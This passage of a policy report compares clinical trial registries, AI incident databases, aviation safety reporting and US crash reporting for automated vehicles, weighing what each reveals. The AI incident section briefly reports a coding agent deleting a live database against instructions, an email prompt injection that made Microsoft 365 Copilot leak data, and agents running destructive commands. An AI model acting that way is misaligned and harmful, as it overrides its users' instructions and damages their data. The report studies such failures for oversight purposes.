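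### Results that cluster at the threshold

Selective reporting can leave traces in reported p-values even when there is no complete record of results to compare them with. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. If results are reported honestly, the frequency of p-values should not change abruptly at that threshold. If researchers adjust their analyses until the p-value falls below 5% (known as p-hacking) or leave out results that stay above it, there will be too many p-values just under 5% and too few just above.

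Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, looked for this pattern in ClinicalTrials.gov. They extracted 10,120 p-values for primary outcomes from 4,810 phase 2 and phase 3 drug trials, and compared trials that sponsors had registered by their start date with those registered later. The number of results jumped at the 5% significance threshold among trials registered late, but not among those registered on time.

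Secondary outcomes showed no jump in either group. This fits the theory, because researchers have less to gain from improving a result that does not decide whether the trial succeeded.

Sponsors that register on time might simply be more honest. To test this, Decker and Ottaviani compared how many results fell just above and just below the threshold, adjusting for the sponsor and for signs of careful research such as blinding and independent monitoring. The gap between early and late registration remained about as large, so it cannot be explained simply by some companies being more careful than others. Differences between teams within the same company could still explain it, and Decker and Ottaviani do not claim to have proved causation.

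Their study also tests something narrower than the law. All its trials were eventually registered and had posted results, so it compares early registration with late registration rather than with no registration. Some of the "late" trials were legal, since the law's deadline falls after enrolment begins.

Decker and Ottaviani cite earlier studies of registration with mixed results. Fang, Gordon and Humphreys (2015) found no evidence that the medical journals' registration requirement had affected publication bias, but Oostrom (2022) found that registration reduced the tendency of antidepressant and antipsychotic trials to favour the sponsor's drug.

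Many sponsors avoid this kind of scrutiny, deliberately or not, by posting results without a p-value. Dechartres, Bond and colleagues (2016), in *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 2,823 completed trials designed to show that one treatment was better than another. Half of them had posted a p-value or an estimate of the treatment's effect, and 60% of these results were significant. The other half had posted only separate figures for each group of patients, although the law calls for appropriate statistical tests.

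Dechartres and colleagues calculated the missing statistical tests for the 929 trials where they could, and found that only 37% of the results were significant. This suggests that sponsors are more likely to post a test when the result is favorable. Some of the gap arose because the trials without tests were smaller and more often compared two active treatments, which makes a significant difference harder to find. Still, outsiders could use the posted figures to calculate results that the sponsors had not stated. They could not do this for another 494 trials, most often because the sponsor had given percentages without the underlying numbers or averages without a measure of spread.

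### Disagreements between registry and journal

A trial's registry entry and journal article are often inconsistent. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) compared the two for 94 phase 3 trials published in leading journals in 2016 and the first half of 2017. They found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the trials, even without counting differences in reported race and ethnicity.

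That figure overstates the problem. It includes items that the researchers could not compare because the two sources used different formats, and many of the differences were small, such as a slightly different average age. The sources differed on the primary outcome for 20 trials (21%). Nineteen of these had different results for the same outcome, and only one listed a different outcome.

Innocent causes are possible here too. An article may have come out before the last data arrived, or the sponsor may have refined its analysis and never updated the registry. Talebi and colleagues did not examine whether the journal versions were more favorable, so their study is evidence of carelessness more than of bias. It also provides little evidence about outcome switching, because it compared articles with the results that sponsors posted afterwards. A sponsor that had already changed its primary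 outcome could have reported the new one in both places.

Studies that compare articles with the original protocols are better at catching switched outcomes. McGauran and colleagues cite reviews in which researchers had added, dropped or changed a primary outcome in about 40% to 60% of cases. These reviews show how common the practice was before the results requirement could have had much effect, so they can't show how much the law reduced it.

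Even so, readers are better off with two public versions of a trial than one, because they can notice when the two disagree and ask why. Before 2007, the journal article was often the only version available.

### Adverse events

Adverse events are medicine's closest equivalent to AI incidents, and drug makers have concealed some important ones. McGauran and colleagues describe two trials of the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in people with or at risk of Alzheimer's disease. The published articles called the drug "well tolerated" and gave figures for deaths but no statistical analysis. By April 2001, the manufacturer had analyzed the combined trials and found a significant increase in deaths. It did not promptly publish this finding or disclose it to the FDA, and the drug stayed on the market until 2004.

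In another case, a trial of the antipsychotic quetiapine found that patients gained significant weight and often stopped taking the drug. The trial went unpublished, and two years later, at medical meetings, the manufacturer presented data indicating that the drug helped psychotic patients lose weight.

Less dramatic omissions are common. McGauran and colleagues cite an analysis of 192 drug trials in which only 46% of the articles stated how often patients stopped treatment because of each specific toxic effect. Turner's group also found that articles on the older antidepressants often reported serious adverse events incompletely or in ways that did not match the FDA's files.

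The registry's compulsory tables of deaths and serious adverse events should help, because sponsors can no longer leave these data out to save space. Dechartres and colleagues cite studies that found registry results more complete than the matching articles. But the tables have not produced a consistent account of harms. Talebi and colleagues examined 93 trials that reported serious adverse events in both the registry and an article, and found that the figures matched in only 41. The figures disagreed in 24, and the researchers could not compare them in the other 28, usually because one source gave a total and the other listed events by type. Serious adverse events, the data that matter most to safety, were the hardest of all the items to compare.

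Researchers have paid much less attention to whether the mandates changed the reporting of harms. Zou and colleagues examined only primary results, and Turner and colleagues looked only at whether the drugs worked. Kaplan and Irvin did find that all 25 of their later trials reported deaths from any cause, compared with 24 of the 30 earlier ones. But the later trials were also more likely to be about survival, so registration may have had little to do with the difference.

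### Whether registration needs a detailed plan

Researchers who declare an outcome in advance can still choose how to analyse it. For example, both desvenlafaxine trials in the misleading pooled analysis had registry numbers, and neither showed a significant benefit under the analysis the company had originally specified. The published article combined the trials and used a different statistical method to deal with patients who had dropped out. The result became significant, and the abstract highlighted it. The article did not mention the individual trials' results until the fifth page of its results section.

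Pooling alone would not have achieved this. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the original method, the benefit was small and not significant (p = 0.27). The company needed to change only the method, not the outcome, and a registry entry that names only the outcome does not prevent such a change.

Economists have tested whether a fuller declaration helps. Their main registry, run by the American Economic Association, requires only basic information and lets researchers choose whether to attach a pre-analysis plan, which states the hypotheses they will test and how. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) covers 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals. Of these articles, 83 reported on registered trials, and 44 of those had a plan.

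Registration alone made no detectable difference to the clustering of results around the significance threshold, but registration with a plan was associated with less clustering at the 5% level. Trials whose registration discussed the required sample size also showed less p-hacking than registered trials without that discussion.

This seems to conflict with Decker and Ottaviani, who found a clear difference in medicine even though trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rarely have a full analysis plan. But the two registries have different requirements. ClinicalTrials.gov requires sponsors to name each outcome with its measure and time point, which already removes many choices, while Brodeur and colleagues call the economics registry's required fields "skeletal". The studies also define registration differently. Decker and Ottaviani counted trials that sponsors had registered by the start date, whereas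 Brodeur and colleagues counted any trial registered before it ended, by which time researchers might have seen much of the data. Randomized trials in economics also have relatively little p-hacking, so registration had less to remove.

Registration most likely works to the extent that it is early and specific. But only 44 articles had plans, and their authors had chosen to write them. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might disappear if plans became compulsory, because some researchers would write vague ones just to satisfy the rule.

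Someone also has to compare the plan with the final report. Brodeur and colleagues cite a review of survey experiments whose original questionnaires were available. About 40% of the studies did not report all their experimental conditions, and about 70% did not report all the outcomes they had measured.

Some journals have gone further with "registered reports", in which they review a study's design and decide whether to publish it before the results exist. Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence from psychology that this increases the number of negative results published. Turner and colleagues favour the approach because it removes the incentive to obtain a positive result, but note that major medical journals have been slow to adopt it.

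### How much credit the law deserves

Most of this evidence compares earlier years with later ones, so it cannot easily separate the law's effect from that of a general change in attitudes. *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability* (Marin dos Santos and Atallah, 2015) provides a check by comparing trials from the same years that had to report results with trials that did not. It covers registered trials of five best-selling antibody drugs used against cancer and inflammatory diseases.

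| Trials | Number | Results posted | Published in a journal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed 2002–2006, before the law | 44 | 14% | 64% | 25% |
| Completed 2008–2012, not covered | 87 | 36% | 70% | 14% |
| Completed 2008–2012, covered | 57 | 70% | 84% | 5% |

Posting rose by 22 percentage points even among trials the law did not cover, which suggests that attitudes or habits were changing anyway. But covered trials were about twice as likely to have posted results as uncovered trials from the same years, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 14-point gap in journal publication could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Covered and uncovered trials also differ in other ways, such as their links to the United States, so comparing them cannot fully isolate the law's effect.

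The claim that the mandate put more results in public view is therefore well supported, and the timing also fits. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that the share of completed trials with posted results rose to 36% for 2007, the year Congress passed the law, while no earlier year had exceeded 24.5%. It is hard to think of another change that would have made sponsors post results in a government database then.

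Moderate evidence suggests that fewer trials with unfavorable results now go unpublished or are reported as successes. Studies consistently show improvement for several kinds of drug, and the mechanism is simple, since a company gains less by hiding a result that it must post anyway. But the size of the effect is uncertain because the later studies include so few trials with unfavorable results, and the journals' rule and public scandals probably caused some of the improvement.

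The evidence that registration reduces outcome switching and p-hacking is weaker. Decker and Ottaviani's findings are the best evidence, because they hold among trials from the same sponsor. The fall in positive heart trials is more striking but much more confounded. The mandate has made more adverse event figures public, but there is little evidence on whether it has made sponsors report harms more fully or honestly.

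## Voluntary reporting of AI incidents

AI has no equivalent of the clinical trial registry, so outsiders mostly rely on voluntary incident databases to learn how deployed systems go wrong. Three of these cover AI in general. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The third, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository, is an independent project.

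### From event to entry

In August 2026, Australia's ABC reported that an AI scribe, software that transcribes medical appointments, had falsely added illegal drug use to a patient's record. About five weeks later, the web page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* listed the story as Incident 1695.

Anyone can submit a story about a possible incident to the AI Incident Database through a web form, which asks for the link, the full text and the relevant dates. An editor then decides whether the story describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to check that there was a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without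 the AI. One good source is enough evidence. Editors do not investigate the claims themselves, so many incident titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

The AIID counts a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A dangerous robot malfunction qualifies if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The AIID would also usually leave out a case where a built-in filter stops an agent from sending a customer list to a stranger. Yet a record of such near misses would show how often agents attempt harmful actions and how well the filters work.

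Editors also look for an existing entry on the same event. They attach later articles, lawsuits and fines to that entry as further reports, and they can treat a coordinated campaign with many victims as one incident. For a new incident, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, then names the alleged developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. The form has no field for how much a system was used, so the scribe entry does not show how many appointments the software transcribed.

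AIM is largely automated. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a feed from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly cause harm), and unrelated news. They then write a summary, tag the type and severity of harm, and look for matching events already in AIM. The OECD does not verify the news reports, and in September 2025 it was still developing a way for the public to submit incidents.

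AIM adds new articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. A death and a lawsuit filed over it a year later would probably count as two entries in AIM but one in the AIID.

AIAAIC began in 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared it with the AIID and submitted an incident to each. Both databases accept submissions from anyone and review them before publication. AIAAIC also includes controversies, such as Adobe's use of competitors' images to train its image generator. It had fields for country, sector and purpose, which the AIID lacked, but reserved its data on impacts for premium members. The two databases had only six fields in common, which makes their entries hard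 to combine.

### Sizes and duplicates

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) lists 1,460 incidents for the AIID, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards for AIM. The latest available figure for AIAAIC is the 1,478 entries used in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026). The AIID has since grown. Its newest incident in late September 2026 was number 1697, but the true count is lower because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates.

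AIM's larger total includes duplicates and entries that don't describe a specific incident, so it does not mean that AIM covers six times as many distinct incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases after removing duplicates and entries about the problem in general.

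The databases also overlap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pooled all three and used a language model to judge whether similar records described the same event. This left 1,901 incidents, although the screening also discarded some AIM events for reasons other than duplication.

### What the press notices

Although anyone can submit to the AIID, few people do. Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of its incidents by May 2024. In newer figures from Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors made 4,932 of 5,866 submissions, or 84%. These contributors mostly rely on journalists. In 2024 the most common sources were The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times.

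An event therefore usually has to interest a reporter, a court or a regulator before it enters a database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that this filter favors sudden, alarming events. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report. None of the 1,331 accounts came from a child. Atherton and McGregor likewise expect the AIID to overrepresent rich countries, prominent companies and English-language news.

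These biases can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an index of AI incidents for insurers, describes two opposing effects. Growing public interest in AI leads to more reports, but individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. The second effect is probably much larger, according to the paper.

The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* reports, using data from AIM, that the number of reported incidents has risen while their share of all AI-related news events has stayed stable. This could mean that incident counts simply follow the volume of AI news, or that actual harm has risen at the same rate as news coverage.

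### How collection shapes the Agent Incident Registry

The best evidence on how collection methods affect incident statistics comes from a newer and narrower database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogs events involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The search covered 17 kinds of source, including existing incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic demonstrations and court records. It produced 602 candidates, and merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Every record needed a retrievable source and a supporting quotation.

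The registry separates realized harm, where somebody suffered a consequence, from demonstrations that harm was possible. One example of realized harm is from July 2025, when a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but they documented no harm to any customer.

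Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involved realized harm. This share depends almost entirely on how the events became public, so it is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an agent failure causes harm.

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the field | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure in use without an attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Vulnerability disclosed by researchers or companies | 199 | 2 (1%) |
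| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

Of the 202 events in the two field categories, 179 (89%) were harmful, compared with five of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations (2%). The rates differ because researchers try to report weaknesses before anyone exploits them, while failures in the field often become public because someone was harmed.

The 38% is an average of these two shares, weighted by the number of records of each kind in the registry. It can therefore change without any deployed agent becoming safer or more dangerous. It would have been about 24% if researchers had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations with the same small share of harm, and 89% if they had published none.

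The 89% is a share of publicly reported failures and attacks, not of all the tasks that agents carried out, so it doesn't measure risk either. People seldom report attacks that safeguards stopped and never report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

For their main estimate, Kumar and colleagues used only the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm, with a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 29%. One security research website was the first source for 75 of the records, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Excluding that website raises the estimate to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%, far outside the original interval. The interval accounts for chance but not for the choice of sources, which affects this estimate more.

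The same problem affects comparisons between products. Among the 336 records, 54% of those about fully autonomous agents involved realized harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants that act only when a user asks. Much of this gap reflects the share of records that were field events, which was 33 of 59 for fully autonomous agents but only seven of 83 for assistants. Among field events alone, the harmful shares were almost the same, at 30 of 33 for fully autonomous agents and six of seven for assistants. Autonomy may still increase risk, but these records cannot establish whether it does.

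One curator assigned or settled the registry's labels, and the second reviewer could see them while checking. The researchers' employer also sells security products for agents, so it could benefit from a long list of agent failures. Neither problem weakens the main finding much, because the gap between 89% and 2% is too wide for a few mistaken labels to explain.

### The aviation model

People who want better AI incident reporting often point to aviation. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers use it to report mistakes and near misses that might otherwise stay unknown.

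NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System gives pilots reasons to be candid. Reports go to NASA rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots. NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees a report and sends the pilot proof of filing, as TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* explains.

A pilot can use this receipt to avoid a fine or a license suspension, though the FAA can still record the violation. The protection applies only if the pilot broke the rule unintentionally, filed the report within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years. It does not cover accidents or crimes.

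The Aviation Safety Reporting System receives first-hand accounts of events that the press never covered. AI incident databases receive few such accounts and cannot protect the people who submit them from regulators or lawsuits. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests a channel that removes identifying details, so that engineers could describe failures without fear of repercussions.

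Even so, the ASRS cannot measure how safe flying is. NASA warns that the reports cannot establish the total frequency of events or a stable trend, as Kumar and colleagues note. Pilots choose whether to report, so a rise in reports about one airport could mean more danger there or just more concern about it. Better protection for people who report AI incidents would produce more accounts with more detail, but they still could not be used to calculate incident rates.

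In August 2026 a coalition of more than 120 organizations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, announced a voluntary scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Participating companies would have to disclose certain agent incidents and preserve detailed records. TinyFish counts nine categories of evidence, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and human approvals. Such records would be far more informative than a news story, but a company that expected them to embarrass it could decline to take part.

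### Uses and limits of incident records

Incident databases are most useful for discovering kinds of failure that nobody thought to test. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, including cases where agents ran destructive commands or published material nobody had asked them to publish. An agent could pass all 1,054 tests and still delete a customer's database on its own. One well-documented case is enough to justify a new test, even if nobody knows how common the failure is.

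Press reports are less useful for working out why a failure happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases mostly hold high-level information, while developers and deployers have the detailed data needed to find causes. In the Agent Incident Registry, the sources for 390 of the 487 records did not show whether safeguards had worked.

Incident databases can provide a rough minimum for the amount of harm, since the true total should be at least the number of genuine cases recorded. But that minimum is only as reliable as the reports, which may contain unproven allegations.

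Trends are harder to establish because incidents can be added long after they happen. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database added an entry about a Kansas police lieutenant whose arrest had made the news in October 2022, and another about a knife attack in Zurich in October 2024. Counting entries by the date of the event avoids mistaking these for new incidents, but it makes recent years look safer than they were until editors add the missing incidents.

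The count can also rise while the incident rate falls. In a study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found eight matching AIM entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, before removing duplicates. They then estimated how many US conversations involved a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot responded badly in those conversations.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
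|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

By these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds while the rate fell by almost half. Someone who looked only at incident counts would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous.

The estimates are uncertain. They are based on OpenAI's figures for how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning and how often its models respond well, and on the assumption that other chatbots are similar. OpenAI measured the responses in conversations it described as "challenging", so applying the results to all relevant conversations probably overstates the harm. Allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use rose while the harm rate fell at only 59%. They could not classify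 the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

The study shows that outsiders can sometimes estimate an incident rate, but in this case they could do so only because a company had chosen to publish the key numbers. The databases provided only examples and a minimum number of cases.

Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to conclude that a country or sector with no recorded incidents has had none. Nor is the absence of recorded incidents evidence that a company's systems are safe, since the company may have few users or little press coverage.

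### Why companies do not contribute

Sean McGregor, who founded the AIID, expected companies and governments to become major contributors, but concedes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that after eight years this has not happened as hoped.

The main reason given for not reporting incidents voluntarily is legal liability. To win damages in an injury lawsuit, a claimant has to establish harm, and an incident report is a written record of harm. Claimants can also demand a company's internal documents during a case, so an honest analysis of what went wrong could become evidence against the company. McGregor cites a March 2026 jury verdict against Meta and Google in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Companies collect user complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws, but avoid calling them incidents.

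This explanation is plausible and matches the reasons Strauss and colleagues gave for corporate secrecy. Competition also discourages reporting, because a company that reports its incidents while its rivals stay silent will look more dangerous than they do, even if its products are safer. Liability does not prevent all disclosure, since some companies disclosed serious incidents in 2026, but companies still chose what to reveal.

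McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but it would give outsiders no more evidence for checking safety claims.

A government database of AI harms could expose powerful companies to lawsuits, whereas companies and officials broadly accept that sharing information about security flaws helps everyone. McGregor therefore recommends that governments begin with AI security incidents and expand later. This may be the most achievable approach, but a database limited to security would omit the false medical record and most of the self-harm cases.

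### Open models and small deployers

Even if every leading developer reported its incidents, those reports would miss many others. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where its developer cannot see what it does. A small business that builds an agent on such a model may be the only organization with a record of its failures.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that independent reporting is urgent. It cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Laws that apply only to models above a certain training cost would miss such systems. The paper proposes judging risk instead by an agent's autonomy, the tools it can use and the setting it works in. It also calls for reporting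 to cover everyone in the supply chain, from the developer to the business that deploys the agent.

Small deployers have less time and expertise for reporting than large ones. Similarly, sponsors with few clinical trials complied with the US trial registry's rules far less often than those with many. Matias and Zhang propose infrastructure that makes reporting easier, common standards, and rules on conflicts of interest. A form short enough for a shop owner to complete would collect less detail than investigators want, but would probably bring in more reports.

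Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research center, recommends combining three channels for reporting AI incidents. Organizations would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, while journalists and members of the public could submit their own reports. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases. CSET bases this recommendation partly on healthcare, where under voluntary reporting some incidents went unreported and researchers could not compare the data. Public reports could reveal incidents that a company had failed to detect or report.

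## Crash reports held by vehicle regulators

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required makers of automated cars to report certain crashes under a directive called the Standing General Order. The agency uses the reports to look for defects that might justify an investigation or a recall. Researchers also use them to compare driverless cars with human drivers, but for that they need to know how far the cars have driven, which the order does not require companies to report.

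### What companies must report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies only to the carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers of driving software named in an attached list. Private owners and drivers have no duty to report.

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road throughout.

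A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Without this margin, the rule would not cover crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver one second before impact. Failed attempts to switch the system on also count.

The company's deadline starts when it has "notice" of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including vehicle data, a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, and the company must report even if it has not verified the facts. It has five calendar days to report if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs towing.

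Companies must report less serious crashes only when they involve automated driving systems, and the reports are due by the 15th of the following month. These are crashes expected to cause more than $1,000 in property damage, and less damaging crashes in which the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

Suppose a driver rear-ends a robotaxi waiting at a traffic light. If a passenger goes to hospital, the operator has five days to report the crash. If the only harm is $3,000 of damage, it has until the middle of the next month. If the damage is $600, it doesn't have to report the crash, though it would if the robotaxi had hit the other car. If the robotaxi were instead a car with a Level 2 system, the manufacturer would have to report only the crash that sent someone to hospital.

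Each report gives the vehicle's make and model, the road conditions, what the vehicle hit, the worst alleged injury, whether police are investigating, and a written narrative. NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets on its web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* and updates them monthly. The agency removes personal information and anything the company has claimed as confidential, and gives the month of each crash but not the day.

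A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. The daily figure is almost three times the statutory rate for withholding clinical trial results.

### The 2025 amendment and the 2026 renewal

The current version of the order took effect on 16 June 2025. A guide from the law firm Sidley, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), calls this version "slightly deregulatory" and notes earlier speculation that the Trump administration would repeal the order.

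| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or vulnerable road user | Report in one day, update after ten | Report in five days, update only if there is news |
| Level 2 crash where the only trigger is a tow | Report in five days | No report |
| Minor crash of an automated driving system | Report every one monthly | Report monthly only if it meets the damage or striking test |
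| Month with no crashes | Report saying so | No report |
| Two companies responsible for one vehicle | Both report | One reports, unless the other knows something different |

NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not begin its follow-up for several days. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly after the most serious crashes.

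Duplicate reports had been a problem. When researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, cleaned the reports on highly automated vehicles for July 2021 to December 2024, they found that 1,692 records described only 977 incidents. But without the empty monthly reports, readers of the files can't tell a company that had no crashes from one that failed to look for them. Companies used to have to state that they had no crashes, and a false statement would have been a violation.

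The order also needs periodic approval from the White House budget office, because federal law limits the paperwork that agencies can impose. NHTSA requested another three years in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published in May. It called this a "reinstatement", which suggests that the approval granted in March 2023 had lapsed. A lapse could matter because companies do not have to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid approval number. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

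NHTSA expects 9,574 reports and updates a year from about 110 companies, at two hours each. The total is 19,208 hours, down from 31,319 under the previous version. This is roughly the work of ten full-time employees across the industry, or about 175 hours a year for the average company. The Texas transportation department and the carmakers' trade association both questioned the estimate, but the agency kept it, saying that many reports are straightforward.

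### Crashes the manufacturer does not know about

Manufacturers have to report only the crashes they learn of, so one that collects little data from its cars has less to report. A robotaxi operator monitors its own fleet and will usually learn of a crash at once. Most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners, and many send little data to the manufacturer. NHTSA warns that a company with good data links may therefore report more crashes than one without them, even if its cars are no more dangerous.

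Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites two fatal crashes from a federal investigation of Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of one, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other, in Philadelphia, when investigators contacted it a month later. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system but had not designed that collection to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, wants any company technically able to monitor its cars to be required to find and report crashes. NHTSA kept the existing definition.

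Good data links do not guarantee prompt reports either. In August 2025 the agency opened an audit of Tesla, whose cars transmit a great deal of data. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to the company that September, lists about 120 Tesla reports, many of them on crashes from several months or more earlier. The agency asks when Tesla first learned of each crash, whether computer outages had interrupted its reporting, and whether it had left out crashes that customers had told it about. The letter makes no finding that Tesla broke the rules, but it shows that the regulator can check a reporting system by comparing crash dates with report dates, which it could not do if companies submitted only annual totals.

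### What companies can keep confidential

Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a report: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the conditions the system is meant to handle), and the narrative. They have to mark the text they consider confidential and justify the request. The agency keeps the marked text out of the public files until its chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid, so even a weak claim can hide information for some time. NHTSA refuses to treat anything else on the form as confidential, because similar facts about ordinary crashes are already public.

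For years, Tesla routinely used these exceptions to withhold the narrative from its reports on driver assistance. A reader could learn that a Tesla had hit a parked vehicle and that an airbag had deployed, but not how the crash unfolded. Waymo's redactions have generally left the sequence of events readable. Waymo also publishes the identification number of every report it uses in its safety statistics, so outsiders can look up the reports and check how the company classified them.

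The industry argues that without redaction, rivals could learn from software versions and operating conditions how fast a company is improving and where its system still struggles. In 2025, after The Washington Post sued NHTSA for withheld crash data, Tesla argued that competitors could use the information to judge how well each version of its system worked. That may be true, but customers and regulators have the same use for it. Without the software version, nobody outside the company and the agency can tell whether crashes became rarer after an update.

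Carmakers also object to the work involved in reporting crashes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Auto Innovators Comment to PRA Notice on SGO* (2021) states that the group's members account for about 99% of new cars and light trucks sold in the United States. In 2026 the group asked for five business days instead of five calendar days to report serious crashes. NHTSA refused because companies can file early and correct the details later.

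Consumer Reports accepts that some technical specifications are trade secrets, but argues that details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". The narrative is the hardest part of a crash report to replace, because the other fields cannot show who moved first or whether the car behaved strangely before the impact.

Redaction was a minor obstacle for *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study that began with those 1,692 records and covered highly automated vehicles. The study found that nearly all the narratives contained redactions and that some companies had withheld the entire text, but only two incidents had narratives too incomplete to classify. Redaction would be a much larger obstacle to a similar study of Tesla's driver-assistance reports.

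### California's separate reports

California began collecting such reports in 2014, seven years before the federal government. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies testing automated vehicles on public roads to report every collision that causes an injury or any amount of property damage. Companies have ten days to file, and the DMV posts the reports online. The reports therefore include many scrapes too minor for a human driver to report.

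The state also introduced an annual disengagement report. A disengagement occurs when the automated system fails and switches off, or when the test driver has to take over for safety. Companies had to list each disengagement and state how many miles they had driven in automated mode. NHTSA does not require companies to report disengagements, which are a kind of near miss, or mileage, which measures exposure.

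Miles per disengagement was a poor measure of safety. A company could improve its score by testing on easy roads or by telling drivers to intervene less often, and a cautious test driver made a good system look bad. Companies also differed in which takeovers they judged necessary for safety. The reporting requirement applied only to testing, so it did not cover the miles that Waymo drove with paying passengers under a deployment permit.

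In 2025 the DMV proposed replacing disengagement reports with more specific data on events such as system failures, hard braking and vehicles that stop and block the road. These events are easier to define than a necessary takeover, and most can occur with nobody in the driver's seat. From July 2026, a separate state law lets police issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company has to pass the notice to the DMV.

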